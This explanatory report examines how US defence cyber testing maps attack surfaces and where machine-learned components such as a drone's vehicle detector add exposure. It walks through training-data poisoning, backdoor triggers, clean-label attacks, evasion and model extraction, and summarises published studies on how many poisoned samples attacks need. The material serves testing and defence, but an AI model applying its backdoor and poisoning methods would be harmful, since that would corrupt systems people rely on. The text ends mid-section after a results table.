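# The Attack Surface of Machine-Learning Components in US Weapons Cybersecurity Testing

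## What is an attack surface in US weapons testing?

In US weapons testing, a system's attack surface is the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The Defense Department requires cyber testing of the systems it buys, from business software to aircraft and ships. Its testers work out the attack surface before they attack anything, and use it to decide where to attack. (Since September 2025 the department has also called itself the Department of War, and its newer documents carry that name.)

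The method originally focused on networks, ports and software interfaces. Some weapons now also contain machine-learning components, which are parts that learned their behaviour from data, such as a program that picks out vehicles in a drone's video. An enemy can corrupt such a part long before anyone installs it, for instance by tampering with the pictures it learns from. Whether testers would examine that early stage depends on how they define the attack surface, who maps it and what they do with the map.

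The definition comes from a glossary entry, NIST's *attack surface*. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US agency that writes security standards for the federal government. The department's current manual for cyber testing during development, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), also known as Manual 5000.103, adopts NIST's definition by reference. It covers the boundary points at which an adversary "can try to enter, cause an effect on, or extract data from" a system, and it applies equally to a single component or to a whole environment. Testers can therefore speak of the attack surface of a destroyer or of one circuit board inside it, provided somebody has first settled where the boundary runs. (The official line, called the authorization boundary, has a section of its own later.)

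An earlier definition, in the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2020), limited the attack surface to the points where an attacker could get in to compromise the system or steal information. NIST's wording also includes points where an attacker can cause an effect without getting in. One example is a missile's antenna, through which a false satellite-navigation signal can pull the missile off course.

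A strike aircraft, for example, has a data link that receives radio messages from other aircraft and the ground, so an enemy might try to send it false ones. Mechanics plug in a maintenance laptop to read fault codes and install software, and malicious code on the laptop could be transferred with the update. Before a flight, the crew uses a mission loader, a portable device that carries routes, maps and target information from a planning computer to the aircraft. Anyone who can alter the files on the planning computer therefore has a route into the aircraft. The laptop and the loader are connected for only minutes at a time, but both are part of the attack surface. The 2020 guidebook called for including limited and temporary connections, support equipment such as a maintenance laptop, and ports not used in normal operation.

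### Drawing the map

A cyber working group maps the attack surface. The programme manager sets up the group at the start of a project, before the first contract, and appoints testers, engineers, security staff, intelligence specialists, and people who operate and maintain the equipment. The group reads the system's documentation (design documents, wiring diagrams, maintenance procedures, lists of parts and suppliers) and looks for every route by which data, software, hardware or people reach the system.

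The Department of Defense's 2020 guidebook has a worked example that lists the attack surface of an imaginary mobile navigation system in nine entries. Eight are pieces of equipment, each described with its interfaces, the information it exchanges and the data it holds. The storage module, for example, has an Ethernet connection and a drive for removable media. An analyst downloads archives from it, a database manager sends it maintenance commands, and it stores navigation and mission data. Although this older method focused on networks, its ninth entry went beyond the equipment to the supply chain, which includes update disks, a website for firmware downloads and the maintenance port through which both kinds of update arrive.

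The group uses this list to produce an attack surface diagram. The Department of War defines the diagram as one that relates a system's missions and essential functions to its components, communication paths, dependencies, possible insiders and attack paths. An attack path is the route an adversary would take from an entry point to something the mission needs. Mapping these paths shows which ports lead to something important, which a list of ports alone would not. For the strike aircraft, one path might run from the laptop's port, across an internal data network, to the computer that controls weapon release.

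The group also has to rank what it finds. Sarah Standard, a cybersecurity official in the department's developmental test office, has shown how the Air Force might do this for an imaginary system that manages emergency vehicles. The table presented by Standard (2025), in *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience*, gives each entry point two scores from 1 to 5, one for how feasible an attack is and one for how capable the likely adversary is:

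| Way in | Feasibility | Adversary | Reason for the feasibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's internal data network, through an Ethernet port | 4 | 5 | The network cannot check who sent a message, but an attacker needs physical access or advanced remote techniques |
| USB ports on the user terminal | 1 | 4 | Administrators have disabled the ports and filled them with epoxy |
| The vendors that supply the gateway and the terminal | 5 | 5 | Test agencies have already carried out successful supply-chain attacks |

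The scores are illustrative, but the order is telling. The vendors rank highest, and they are also the entry point furthest from the vehicle.

The group next carries out a mission-based cyber risk assessment to work out what a successful attack would do to the mission. A common form is a tabletop wargame in which some players attack and others defend, with the system's operators and design engineers taking part. In Standard's example, the players consider the Ethernet port from the first row of the table. An attacker who gets in through the port cuts off navigation data to the terminal, dispatchers can no longer see where their vehicles are, and the group rates the impact as high. The group then gives the test planners a set of attack scenarios, a ranked list of suspected weaknesses and recommendations on what to test. Testers may still look elsewhere, since the department wants these assessments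 to inform testing and not to limit it.

### From the map to the attack

Developmental testing comes first. It is meant to find faults while engineers can still fix them cheaply, so it runs in cycles of test, fix and retest. The contractor tests its own work, the government runs acceptance tests on what the contractor delivers, and government teams then run their own tests. The Department of War's manual lists 26 types of test, including penetration testing, reverse engineering, supply chain tests and hunts for malicious code that may already be in the system. When attacking real equipment would be dangerous, the team uses a laboratory, a cyber range (a closed network built for such tests) or a digital copy of the system.

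Each plan must name the system under test, which can be anything from a subcomponent to a group of connected systems and includes representative users and maintenance devices, such as laptops. The plan must also define how far the team may move inside the system, and the team and the system's owner agree on lists of what the team may and may not attack. Planners may not leave out a component on the grounds that they already know it will fail.

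Operational testing follows, in which typical users operate a representative system. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (here "the operational test office") oversees it for major weapons. It has two stages. In the first, the cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment (here "the cooperative assessment"), testers look for weaknesses openly, with the programme's help. They also gather the results of all earlier tests and learn the system well enough to prepare the second stage. In that stage, the adversarial assessment, a team acts as an enemy and attacks a military unit trained and equipped with the system. The testers measure how the attack affects the unit's mission and how well its defenders notice the attack, respond and recover.

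The Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force (OPTEVFOR) has a red team, a group certified by the National Security Agency to imitate enemy attacks. According to OPTEVFOR's *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025), a new version of a system that has already been through cyber testing may not need another round if the programme has not corrected the faults found last time, no change has opened a new attack path and no new threat has appeared. In that case, an earlier verdict of "Not Cyber Survivable" carries forward. The second condition makes the map of the attack surface important well after the first test, because testers can recognise a new attack path only by comparing it with the old ones.

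### How the guidance changed

For about a decade, testers learned this sequence as six numbered phases. The department issued its cybersecurity test guidebook in July 2015, published a second edition in April 2018 and revised that edition in February 2020. Phase 1 was to understand the security requirements, and Phase 2 was to characterize the attack surface. Phases 3 and 4 were the developmental tests, first cooperative and then adversarial, and Phases 5 and 6 were the two operational assessments. The phases followed the milestones of a traditional weapons purchase. That approach suits software less well than a system that engineers design once and then build, because software keeps changing after delivery.

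Version 3 of the guidebook, published in June 2025 and limited to developmental testing, dropped the phase numbers. Standard's slides from the following month include the line "No more six phases." Manual 5000.103, in force since February 25, 2026, made the new approach policy. *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, now lists characterizing the attack surface as one of six recurring planning activities. The other five are reviewing the cyber requirements, studying current threats, identifying critical functions, using earlier test results and running the risk assessments.

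The Department of Defense's 2020 guidebook already called for repeating the first two phases whenever the design, threat or operating environment changed significantly. The larger difference is that the guidebook gives advice, while the Department of War's manual assigns duties. The manual also names events that should lead testers to reassess the risks, including recurring software releases, new components, newly discovered vulnerabilities, and changes to a supplier's development environment or to the channels that distribute software. A table in the manual lists twelve kinds of attack surface element for working groups to consider, one of which is AI.

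Manual 5000.103 covers only developmental testing. The parent policy for operational testing is Manual 5000.99, the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024). The operational test office followed it in February 2025 with a cyber guidebook, which replaced a 2018 memorandum and kept both the cooperative and the adversarial assessment. The guidebook is meant to apply until the developmental and operational test offices publish joint guidance. The two offices have been presenting their work together for some time. For example, Standard and Thomas (2023) presented *DoD Joint Cyber T&E Policy and Guidance* on behalf of both.

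The joint guidance does not seem to have been issued, though the evidence is thin. In October 2025 OPTEVFOR described it as forthcoming. In July 2026 a Department of War instruction on testing cyber weapons still referred to separate developmental and operational rules, but those rules could stay in force alongside a joint guidebook. For now, the vocabulary varies among testers. OPTEVFOR's handbook came out four months after Version 3 but still describes the six phases of 2020, so a Navy programme's developmental testers can be using Version 3 while its operational testers cite the 2020 phases.

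### How a machine-learning component is made

Mapping the attack surface of a learned component requires knowing how it is built. To build the program that finds vehicles in a drone's video, for example, engineers first collect training data, the examples from which the model will learn. These are thousands of video frames shot at different heights, in different places and weather. Labellers then attach a label to each frame, which is the answer the model should give. For this detector, a label is a box around each vehicle and a word for its type.

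The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program runs a batch of frames through the model, compares the output with the labels and computes an error score, called the loss. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, one step replaces the weights *w* with *w* − η∇*L*(*w*), where *L* is the loss, ∇*L* is its slope with respect to the weights and η is a small step size. Training repeats this step many thousands of times. The model's rule for recognizing a truck comes from this process, not from a programmer. The rule is spread across the weights, and engineers generally cannot determine it by inspecting them.

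Engineers then evaluate the model by running it on labelled frames that they kept out of training and counting how often it is right. If the score is good enough, they save the model as a file in a model registry, which stores the model's versions and records which one is approved for use. Deployment means copying the approved file to the drone's computer, which loads the weights and applies them to live video. Running a finished model on new input is called inference, and it normally leaves the weights unchanged.

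A detector that works well over farmland may do badly over desert, or miss a vehicle that entered service after the detector was trained. Engineers then gather new footage, often from the field, have it labelled, retrain the detector (sometimes starting from the old weights) and send the new version to the drones as an update.

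## How does the analysis change when part of a weapon is machine-learned?

The maps described so far rank entry points by judgement. *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) offers a more exact method, designed for ordinary software such as mail and file servers. Applying it to a drone with a learned vehicle detector shows which attacks on a learned component the method captures and which it misses.

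### A formal measure

Manadhata and Wing describe a program's attack surface in terms of methods, channels and untrusted data items. Methods are the parts of a program that receive outside data or send data out, such as a routine that reads a configuration file. Channels are the connections through which someone reaches those methods, such as a network socket. Untrusted data items are stored data, usually files, that the program reads or writes and that an attacker might also reach. They matter because an attacker who cannot connect to a program may still be able to write to a file it will read later.

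Each of these resources gets a weight, which is its damage potential divided by the effort of using it. For a method, damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, since an attacker who takes over the method gains them. Effort depends on the access rights that the attacker must first acquire. The measure of a whole system is then a set of three sums:

⟨ Σ *d*(*m*)/*e*(*m*), Σ *d*(*c*)/*e*(*c*), Σ *d*(*i*)/*e*(*i*) ⟩

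Here *m* runs over the methods, *c* over the channels and *i* over the untrusted data items, while *d* is damage potential and *e* is effort.

Manadhata, Wing and colleagues applied this measure to two file-transfer programs, Wu-FTPD and ProFTPD, in *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Two FTP Daemons*. They gave a damage potential of 5 to methods with full administrator privileges and 3 to methods with an ordinary user's privileges. They scored effort as 5 for administrator access, 3 for a normal login and 1 for no login. Wu-FTPD scored 392.33 for methods, 1.00 for channels and 17.60 for data items. ProFTPD scored lower for methods, at about 322, and had fewer known vulnerabilities (three reports against seven in one public database). Two programs are thin evidence, but Manadhata and Wing also found that most of the security patches they studied in open-source software reduced the measured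 attack surface.

The numbers depend on values the analyst chooses. Manadhata and Wing therefore compare only similar systems, such as two versions of the same program. They also assume that every resource contains an exploitable flaw, because nobody can predict which resources will have one.

### The measure applied to a drone

Consider a hypothetical reconnaissance drone that carries the vehicle detector described earlier. An operator watches the detector's output, and maintainers replace the model file on board through a maintenance port. With the scale from the file-transfer study, and much simplification, the drone's attack surface might look like this:

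| Resource | Kind | Damage potential | Effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command handler, which carries out radio commands | Method | 5 | 3 | 1.67 |
| Frame reader, which passes camera images to the detector | Method | 3 | 1 | 3.00 |
| File loader, which reads the model and mission files at start-up | Method | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Update installer | Method | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Radio link | Channel | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
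| Camera | Channel | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Maintenance port | Channel | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Model file | Data item | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Mission file | Data item | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |

The drone's measure is ⟨6.67, 2.33, 0.53⟩. The frame reader has the highest ratio because anyone on the ground can put something in front of the camera. The measure therefore captures one attack specific to machine learning, called evasion, in which an enemy paints or covers a vehicle so that the detector misses it. The model file has the lowest ratio because replacing it requires administrator access to the drone.

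Now suppose an enemy tampered with the detector's training footage so that the detector ignores any truck with a certain mark on its roof. The poisoned drone has the same methods, channels and files as a clean one, with the same privileges and access rights, so it gets the same score. The measure gets the exposure wrong, but the equal scores alone don't show this. Manadhata and Wing set out to measure exposure, and a program with a known bug would also score the same as one without it.

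Under their definition, a file belongs to the attack surface only if the system reads or writes it. The drone reads the model file but never the training footage, so the footage doesn't count, even though the model's weights came from it. The effort score is misleading too. The model file scores 5 because of the effort needed to replace it on the drone, but an enemy can tamper with the footage without access to the drone. If engineers collected some of the footage from a website where anyone can post, the effort would be closer to 1. At a score of 1, the model file's ratio would rise from 0.20 to 1.00 without any change to the drone.

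The theory behind the attack surface measure covers more than the measure does. Manadhata and Wing represent a system and its surroundings as machines that pass data to one another, and they define a potential attack as any sequence of events in which the system takes in or sends out data. Suppose an enemy alters footage, a training computer reads it and writes a model file, and the drone loads that file six months later. This sequence would be a potential attack. But the attack surface includes only the drone's own resources, so it covers only the last step, in which an honest maintainer installs an approved file.

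An analyst could instead include the training computers in the system, which would make the footage archive an untrusted data item. The measure would still rate the archive too low, because it rates data items by type. A labelled photograph of a truck would count for no more than any other file, although enough altered photographs could change the behaviour of a whole fleet. Manadhata and Wing acknowledge that their sums mislead when one resource has far worse consequences than the rest. By their arithmetic, a system with 1,000 entry points rated 1 looks worse than one with a single entry point rated 999. They do not expect such extremes among similar systems, but a training set that every drone shares could be such a case.

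There may also be no faulty code to find. Manadhata and Wing define a vulnerability as an error that an attacker can exploit, where an error makes software depart from its specification. In the poisoned drone, the frame reader reads frames correctly and the detector does its arithmetic correctly. The harm comes from the values of the weights, which have no written specification.

### The drone's surface by life-cycle stage

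Public catalogues of attacks on machine learning are a better starting point for such a component. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It separates attackers who can alter training data from those who can alter the model, the source code or the inputs during use, and it covers whether the attacker also controls the labels. MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of tactics and techniques against AI systems based on real attacks and red-team demonstrations.

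The Defense Department (DoD) has already arranged much of ATLAS by life-cycle stage. Its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) describes how an attacker can poison a model during development by adding examples to the training data, changing existing examples or their labels, or altering the learning process or the model itself. The guide also lists 23 threats after deployment, including evasion, theft of the model, flooding the system with junk data, and training that continues in the field.

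Applying the two catalogues to the hypothetical drone gives a different map from the one above:

| Place | Who can write to it | What reaches the drone | When the effect appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training footage | Data suppliers, film crews, anyone who posts footage that engineers collect | Weights learned partly from altered frames | Often months later, perhaps only when a trigger is in view |
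| Labels | Labellers, their supervisors, administrators of the labelling software | Weights learned from wrong boxes or vehicle types | After the next training run and update |
| Starting model and software libraries | Outside developers, hosting sites | Inherited weights or code | When the drone loads the file, or when a trigger is in view |
| Training pipeline | Engineers, cloud administrators, automated accounts | Weights from an altered training process | After the next training run and update |
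| Evaluation data and software | Test staff, contractors | A model that should have failed its test | When the drone meets the case that the test missed |
| Model registry | Engineers with release rights, administrators | A different model file, or one that nobody approved | At the next installation |
| Update path | Maintainers, network operators, anyone who controls the maintenance laptop | A substituted or outdated model file | At installation or start-up |
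| Camera view | Anyone on the ground | Images meant to mislead the detector | At once |
| Field recordings kept for retraining | Anyone the drone films, and staff who select the footage | Weights of the next version | After retraining and the next update |

Only the update path and the camera view are much like the entries in the first table. In the places further up, most people with write access have legitimate accounts and never go near a drone. The delay between an attack and its effect also makes the attack hard to trace. A labeller might mark one type of truck as civilian in January, engineers might train the detector in March and release it in May, and the drone might first miss such a truck in September. Testers who attacked the drone itself in August could find its ports closed and its model file genuine.

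An attack at one of these places can also affect the others. What the drone's camera records in the field can end up in the next training set, so an enemy could influence the next version of the detector without getting into any computer, for example by driving decoys past the drone week after week. The effect would depend on how engineers select and label the recordings.

DoD notes that a model's attack surface depends on when it stops learning. If engineers fix the weights before release, data recorded in the field can affect the model only when it is next retrained. A drone that kept learning in flight would in effect let people on the ground change its weights, and the damage could appear during the same mission.

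The table covers only attacks that put something into the drone. NIST's definition of an attack surface also includes points where an enemy can take data out, and for a learned component the most valuable data may be the model. The ATLAS techniques in the tailoring guide include copying a model, training a substitute for it and checking an attack before using it. An enemy who recovered a crashed drone could copy the model file and test disguises against it in a workshop until one worked, and the drone's operators would see nothing until the disguise appeared in the field.

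### What the official guidance covers

The Department of War gives AI one row in Manual 5000.103's table of attack surface elements. Cyber working groups should consider poisoning of training data and model parameters, "susceptibility of altered analytics and other attacks," and model extraction, the theft of a model or a close copy. The row does not name evasion, although "other attacks" would cover it.

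Much of the drone's map belongs in three other rows of the same table, those for software factories (the facilities and automated tools that produce and deploy software), the supply chain and commercial cloud services. For software factories, the department wants an evaluation of the development pipelines and, if possible, of the development environment before anyone generates code. For the supply chain, it wants the origin of software, libraries, firmware and hardware. None of the three rows mentions training data or labels. A working group could give each row to a different specialist, cover the training computers and the model registry well, and still overlook the company that labels the footage. The manual provides for AI experts in the group only "as appropriate."

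The manual's reporting rules only partly suit machine-learned components. Reports on supply chain tests should describe any checksum variances. A checksum is a short number, computed from a file, that changes if anyone alters the file. Comparing checksums would expose an enemy who swapped the model file between the registry and the drone, but not poisoned training data, because the poisoned file is the original and its checksum is correct. The same reporting list includes the effects of environmental triggers and any anomalies in a component's behaviour, which suit a poisoned detector better. The manual's notes on threat hunting also mention trying to set off hidden triggers with automated fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs.

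Operational testers have less guidance on AI, with only one line in a checklist in their February 2025 cyber guidebook. When testers record an attack, they enter details including an address, a port and a privilege level. These details suit an attack through the drone's maintenance port. For poisoned footage, they might be the address of a labelling company's server, an ordinary web port and a junior labeller's privilege level. Even if all three entries were correct, a reader would not learn how many frames the attacker altered, which version of the model was trained on them or what the drone now fails to detect.

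DoD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.101, 2024), a separate manual for AI, goes further. Live-fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is, must include data poisoning, interrogation (querying a model to obtain information), evasion and extraction for AI-enabled systems. Testers must also consider the "expanded attack surface" of the data, the model and the sensors, in both learning and use. This is the clearest official statement that the attack surface includes training.

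Manual 5000.101 also requires the programme manager to give test organizations access to training data and technical specifications of the model. Test organizations work with the manager on contract terms for access to the developer's computing environment, datasets and trained models. Test plans must account for accidental or malicious poisoning and state when and how often models are trained, including during the test.

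However, the manual gives no procedure for carrying out any of the attacks, and its glossary is not always useful. It defines extraction as retrieving information or features from data with AI techniques, which is a use of AI, not an attack on it. Its definition of data poisoning is better because it includes tampering with validation and test data. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the vehicle detector does. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

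Developmental testers were due to get more detailed advice. Standard's July 2025 slides, available from the department's cybersecurity information centre, CSIAC (2025), list an online Appendix M to the *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation Guidebook*. The appendix covers cyber testing of AI-enabled systems and is marked "AUGUST" in the slides. The guidebook is on a site that requires a department access card, and it is unclear whether the appendix came out as planned.

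The tailoring guide is the official document closest to the life-cycle map. DoD published the second version in July 2025, mainly for people who secure and authorize AI systems. It applies to weapons as well as office systems. For each stage of the life cycle, it matches threats to security controls, which are standard protections such as limiting who can log in. DoD presents these lists as a starting point and lets each organization choose the controls that suit its system.

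Against poisoning, the guide relies mainly on configuration control, identity checks and encryption, along with monitoring to make sure that a model trains on the correct data. It also recommends documenting the origin and reliability of data. Access controls would stop an outsider from altering the archive, but they would not stop a bribed labeller with a valid account or an enemy who stages a scene for the drone to film. DoD adds that supply-chain security is not enough and that AI needs testing in realistic, contested conditions.

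### Are the usual software methods enough?

There is a good case for treating a model as one more piece of software. It is a file that engineers produce with a pipeline and keep in a registry, and that maintainers install through a port. Testers already know how to attack all of these. An enemy with a stolen administrator password for the model registry does not need to understand machine learning, and a programme that focuses on exotic attacks may neglect password security. Official practice tends to treat AI this way. In the tailoring guide, DoD applies its ordinary risk-management process to AI, with adjustments. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, likewise extends its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI.

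Other parts of the guidance also support analyzing machine-learned components separately. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page from DoD's research and engineering office, says that AI requires assessment methods and tools that are "still emerging." DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that black-box or AI components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios. Both statements concern testing in general, but they matter for security because an attacker can choose an untested scenario.

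Testers who distrust a piece of software can read its source code, or rebuild the program from source and compare the result with the delivered copy. These checks are less useful for a machine-learned model. Testers can learn very little from reading a detector's weights. Retraining the model for comparison may not work either, because repeated training on the same data can produce different models, as DoD Manual 5000.101 points out. A mismatch would then not prove that the model had been tampered with. Even a match would show only that the delivered model came from the stated data, which might be poisoned.

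Each view is right for a different part of the life cycle. The usual methods cover most of the risk to the registry, the update path and the accounts that run the training pipeline, provided someone includes these when mapping the attack surface. The methods are much weaker for training footage, labels and the camera view, where an enemy can do harm through permitted actions such as submitting a video, choosing a label or driving past a drone. A test for unauthorized access will not find these weaknesses.

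For those places, a working group needs to know which data went into each version of a model and who could change it. Without these records, testers who find that a detector ignores a certain truck cannot easily tell sabotage from a labelling mistake. The Department of War already has working groups ask for contract terms under which developers hand over information about their development environments and software pipelines. A group could ask for the history of the training data in the same contract.

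## How does corrupted training data change a model?

Training lowers a model's average error over all its data, so a fairly small number of altered examples can add a hidden rule without making the model noticeably worse at its normal work. The number needed depends heavily on the kind of model. A few hundred documents can be enough for a language model trained on billions of words, while an attack on a detector of military vehicles needed a large share of the images and was still unreliable.

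### Why a model learns the trigger

An attacker could make the drone's detector from the earlier example ignore trucks with a mark on the roof by adding frames of marked trucks to the training data without boxes around the trucks. This in effect labels the trucks as background. The hidden rule the detector learns, to ignore marked trucks, is called a backdoor, and the mark is its trigger.

A very simplified detector might give each object a score *s* = *u*·*x* + *v*·*t* and report a vehicle when the score is above zero. Here *x* represents the object's ordinary features, such as wheels and a cab, and *u* represents their weights. The value *t* is 1 if the mark is visible and 0 if it isn't, and *v* is the mark's weight. Each training step changes *v* in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to *s*, multiplied by *t*. On an ordinary frame *t* is 0, so the frame has no effect on *v*.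 On a poisoned frame, the detector at first reports a vehicle where the frame is labeled as having none, which produces a high loss. Each such frame pushes *v* further below zero, until the mark lowers the score by more than the wheels and cab raise it. The poisoned frames also push *u* down, but thousands of correctly labeled truck frames push it back up.

When no mark is in view, *v* is multiplied by zero, so the trained detector does about as well on ordinary footage as one trained on clean data. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) states more generally that a backdoored model has low error on both the corrupted training set and clean data not used in training. Adding clean footage doesn't weaken the attack much. If the step size and the number of frames per step stay fixed, the total push on *v* in one pass through the data depends on the number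 of poisoned frames, regardless of how many clean frames surround them.

A real network learns to respond to the attacker's mark using weights that also serve other purposes. The attacker therefore needs a mark that is easy for the network to detect, looks much the same every time and rarely appears in clean data.

### The attacker's problem

Researchers write poisoning as an optimization problem with two levels, one inside the other:

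Outer level: choose *P*, with at most *k* examples, to minimize *A*(*ŵ*)

Inner level: *ŵ* = the weights *w* that minimize Σ *L*(*f*(*x*; *w*), *y*) over all (*x*, *y*) in *D* ∪ *P*

*D* is the honest training data and *P* is the set of poisoned examples, in notation close to that of *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021). Each example has an input *x* and a label *y*. The model's output for *x* is *f*(*x*; *w*), and *L* is the loss. The inner level is the engineers' ordinary training, which produces the weights *ŵ*. *A* is the attacker's loss, which is low when the attack works. Solving the problem exactly would require training a new model for every candidate *P*, so attackers approximate the solution or pick a plausible *P* by hand.

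What the attacker wants determines *A*. To lower accuracy in general, the attacker makes *A* the negative of the model's average loss on clean data. That kind of damage is conspicuous. A detector that fails completely on one class will not get through testing unnoticed, as Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) argue in *AutoDetect*, a study from the Dutch research organization TNO. In an attack on one target, *A* is the loss on a single chosen image paired with a wrong answer, so the model might misread one particular photograph of a bridge and no other. For a backdoor, *A* is the average of

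*L*(*f*(*x*; *w*), *y*) + *L*(*f*(*T*(*x*); *w*), *y*′)

where *T* adds the trigger to an input and *y*′ is the answer the attacker wants. The first term keeps the model accurate on clean inputs, and the second makes the trigger work.

Attackers also differ in what they can change. In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels but not the images. According to *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), relabelling a class that makes up a share β of the data lowers overall accuracy by at most β. If mobile missile launchers were 0.5 percent of the vehicles in the drone's footage, a detector that missed every launcher would lose only half a percentage point of accuracy, provided it did as well as before on everything else. The paper extends the argument to radar, where small, slow targets can be rare and important.

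Clean-label poisoning leaves every label correct. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) distinguishes clean-label attacks, in which the legitimate trainer labels the data, from corrupted-label attacks, in which the attacker does. An attacker who wanted the detector to mistake a military truck for a civilian one could supply footage of civilian trucks that carry the mark. Honest labellers would label them as civilian, and the detector could learn to treat the mark as evidence of a civilian truck.

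The model learns the rule only weakly from such frames because the truck's ordinary features already explain the label, so the loss is low and *v* hardly moves. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) got around this in two ways, by slightly distorting each image so that its ordinary features became misleading and by poisoning more images. *Narcissus* (2022) poisoned only 0.05 percent of the training set. The attacker had to know only what typical examples of the target class looked like, and the trigger also worked as a physical object. Many strong clean-label attacks still required the attacker to train a substitute model or use some extra computation to produce a trigger. *Checkerboard* (2026) avoids both by using a fixed pattern from a formula.

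### How many poisoned examples does an attack need?

Backdoors in image classifiers date from *BadNets*, a 2017 paper by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. Researchers still use its method. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), researchers stamped a 3-by-3-pixel white square into the corner of 5, 10 or 20 percent of the training images and relabelled those images as class 0. They then stamped the same square on test images to see how many the model would put in class 0. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that the *BadNets* experiments achieved very high success rates with this method and preserved accuracy on clean images. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, recounts that *BadNets* also showed that a backdoor could survive transfer learning, in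 which engineers adapt a trained model to a new task.

For years, researchers stated the size of an attack as a percentage of the training data. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the text in Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a typical training set for language models. If an attack needs a fixed percentage of the training data, larger models should be harder to poison because they train on more text.

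Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights and trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set and ran every combination three times. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model with the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

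The team measured success by adding the trigger to 300 test prompts and calculating how much the perplexity of the output rose. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and a rise of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents were 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

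Smaller experiments supported the same conclusion. The team resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoning rate varied from 0.1 to 5 percent, but the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples. The researchers also fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a small, specialized dataset) to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

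The simplified detector above would behave similarly, since clean frames don't change the weight on the mark. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. In their tests, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many were packed into the same step.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that commercial models go through, and Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and their effects as low-stakes. The figure of 250 is specific to this attack on these models. The finding that a larger dataset is not, by itself, a defence may also apply to weapons.

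### Vehicle detectors, overhead images and radar

An object detector has to locate each object as well as name it, so there are more ways to attack it and more ways for an attack to fail. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) made detectors miss people who were near a particular T-shirt or hat. In most of the 19 test videos, which had about 11,800 frames in total, the attack succeeded all or nearly all the time, despite changes in distance, angle and light. Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, resisted the attack better than single-pass detectors when the attacker controlled only the training data, but not when the attacker also controlled the training process.

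Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) had less success with poisoned data alone in *BadDet+*. They trained detectors on traffic signs with digitally added blue squares, then tested them on pictures of real signs with real squares. When they deleted the boxes around marked signs from the training data, as in the drone example, one modern detector missed the signs in 70 percent of the physical tests, but Faster R-CNN missed them in fewer than 1 percent. Their own method raised the Faster R-CNN figure to about 62 percent. However, it adds a penalty to the loss whenever the detector recognizes a marked object, so the attacker has to control the training software.

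Attempts to make a detector mislabel an object had a different weakness. After one older attack, Faster R-CNN gave the false label to 94 percent of the marked physical signs, but it also gave the true label to 99 percent, so an operator would usually have seen both. The results may disagree with those of Ma and colleagues partly because Ma's team hid only people, while Dunnett's tried to hide any marked sign.

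Liezenga and colleagues ran the test most similar to the drone case. They collected 1,456 images of military trucks, tanks and civilian cars, added a coloured patch to some of the training images and relabelled the objects in those images as military trucks. They then trained two versions of YOLO, a common single-pass detector, and tried patches of several sizes. The table gives the best result for the attacker in each case. The F1 score combines missed objects and false alarms in one figure. Clean detectors scored 94 to 95.

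| Detector | Share of images poisoned | Highest attack success | F1 score on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 10.0% | 87.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 39.4% | 79.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 49.5% | 69.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 28.9% | 80.1 |
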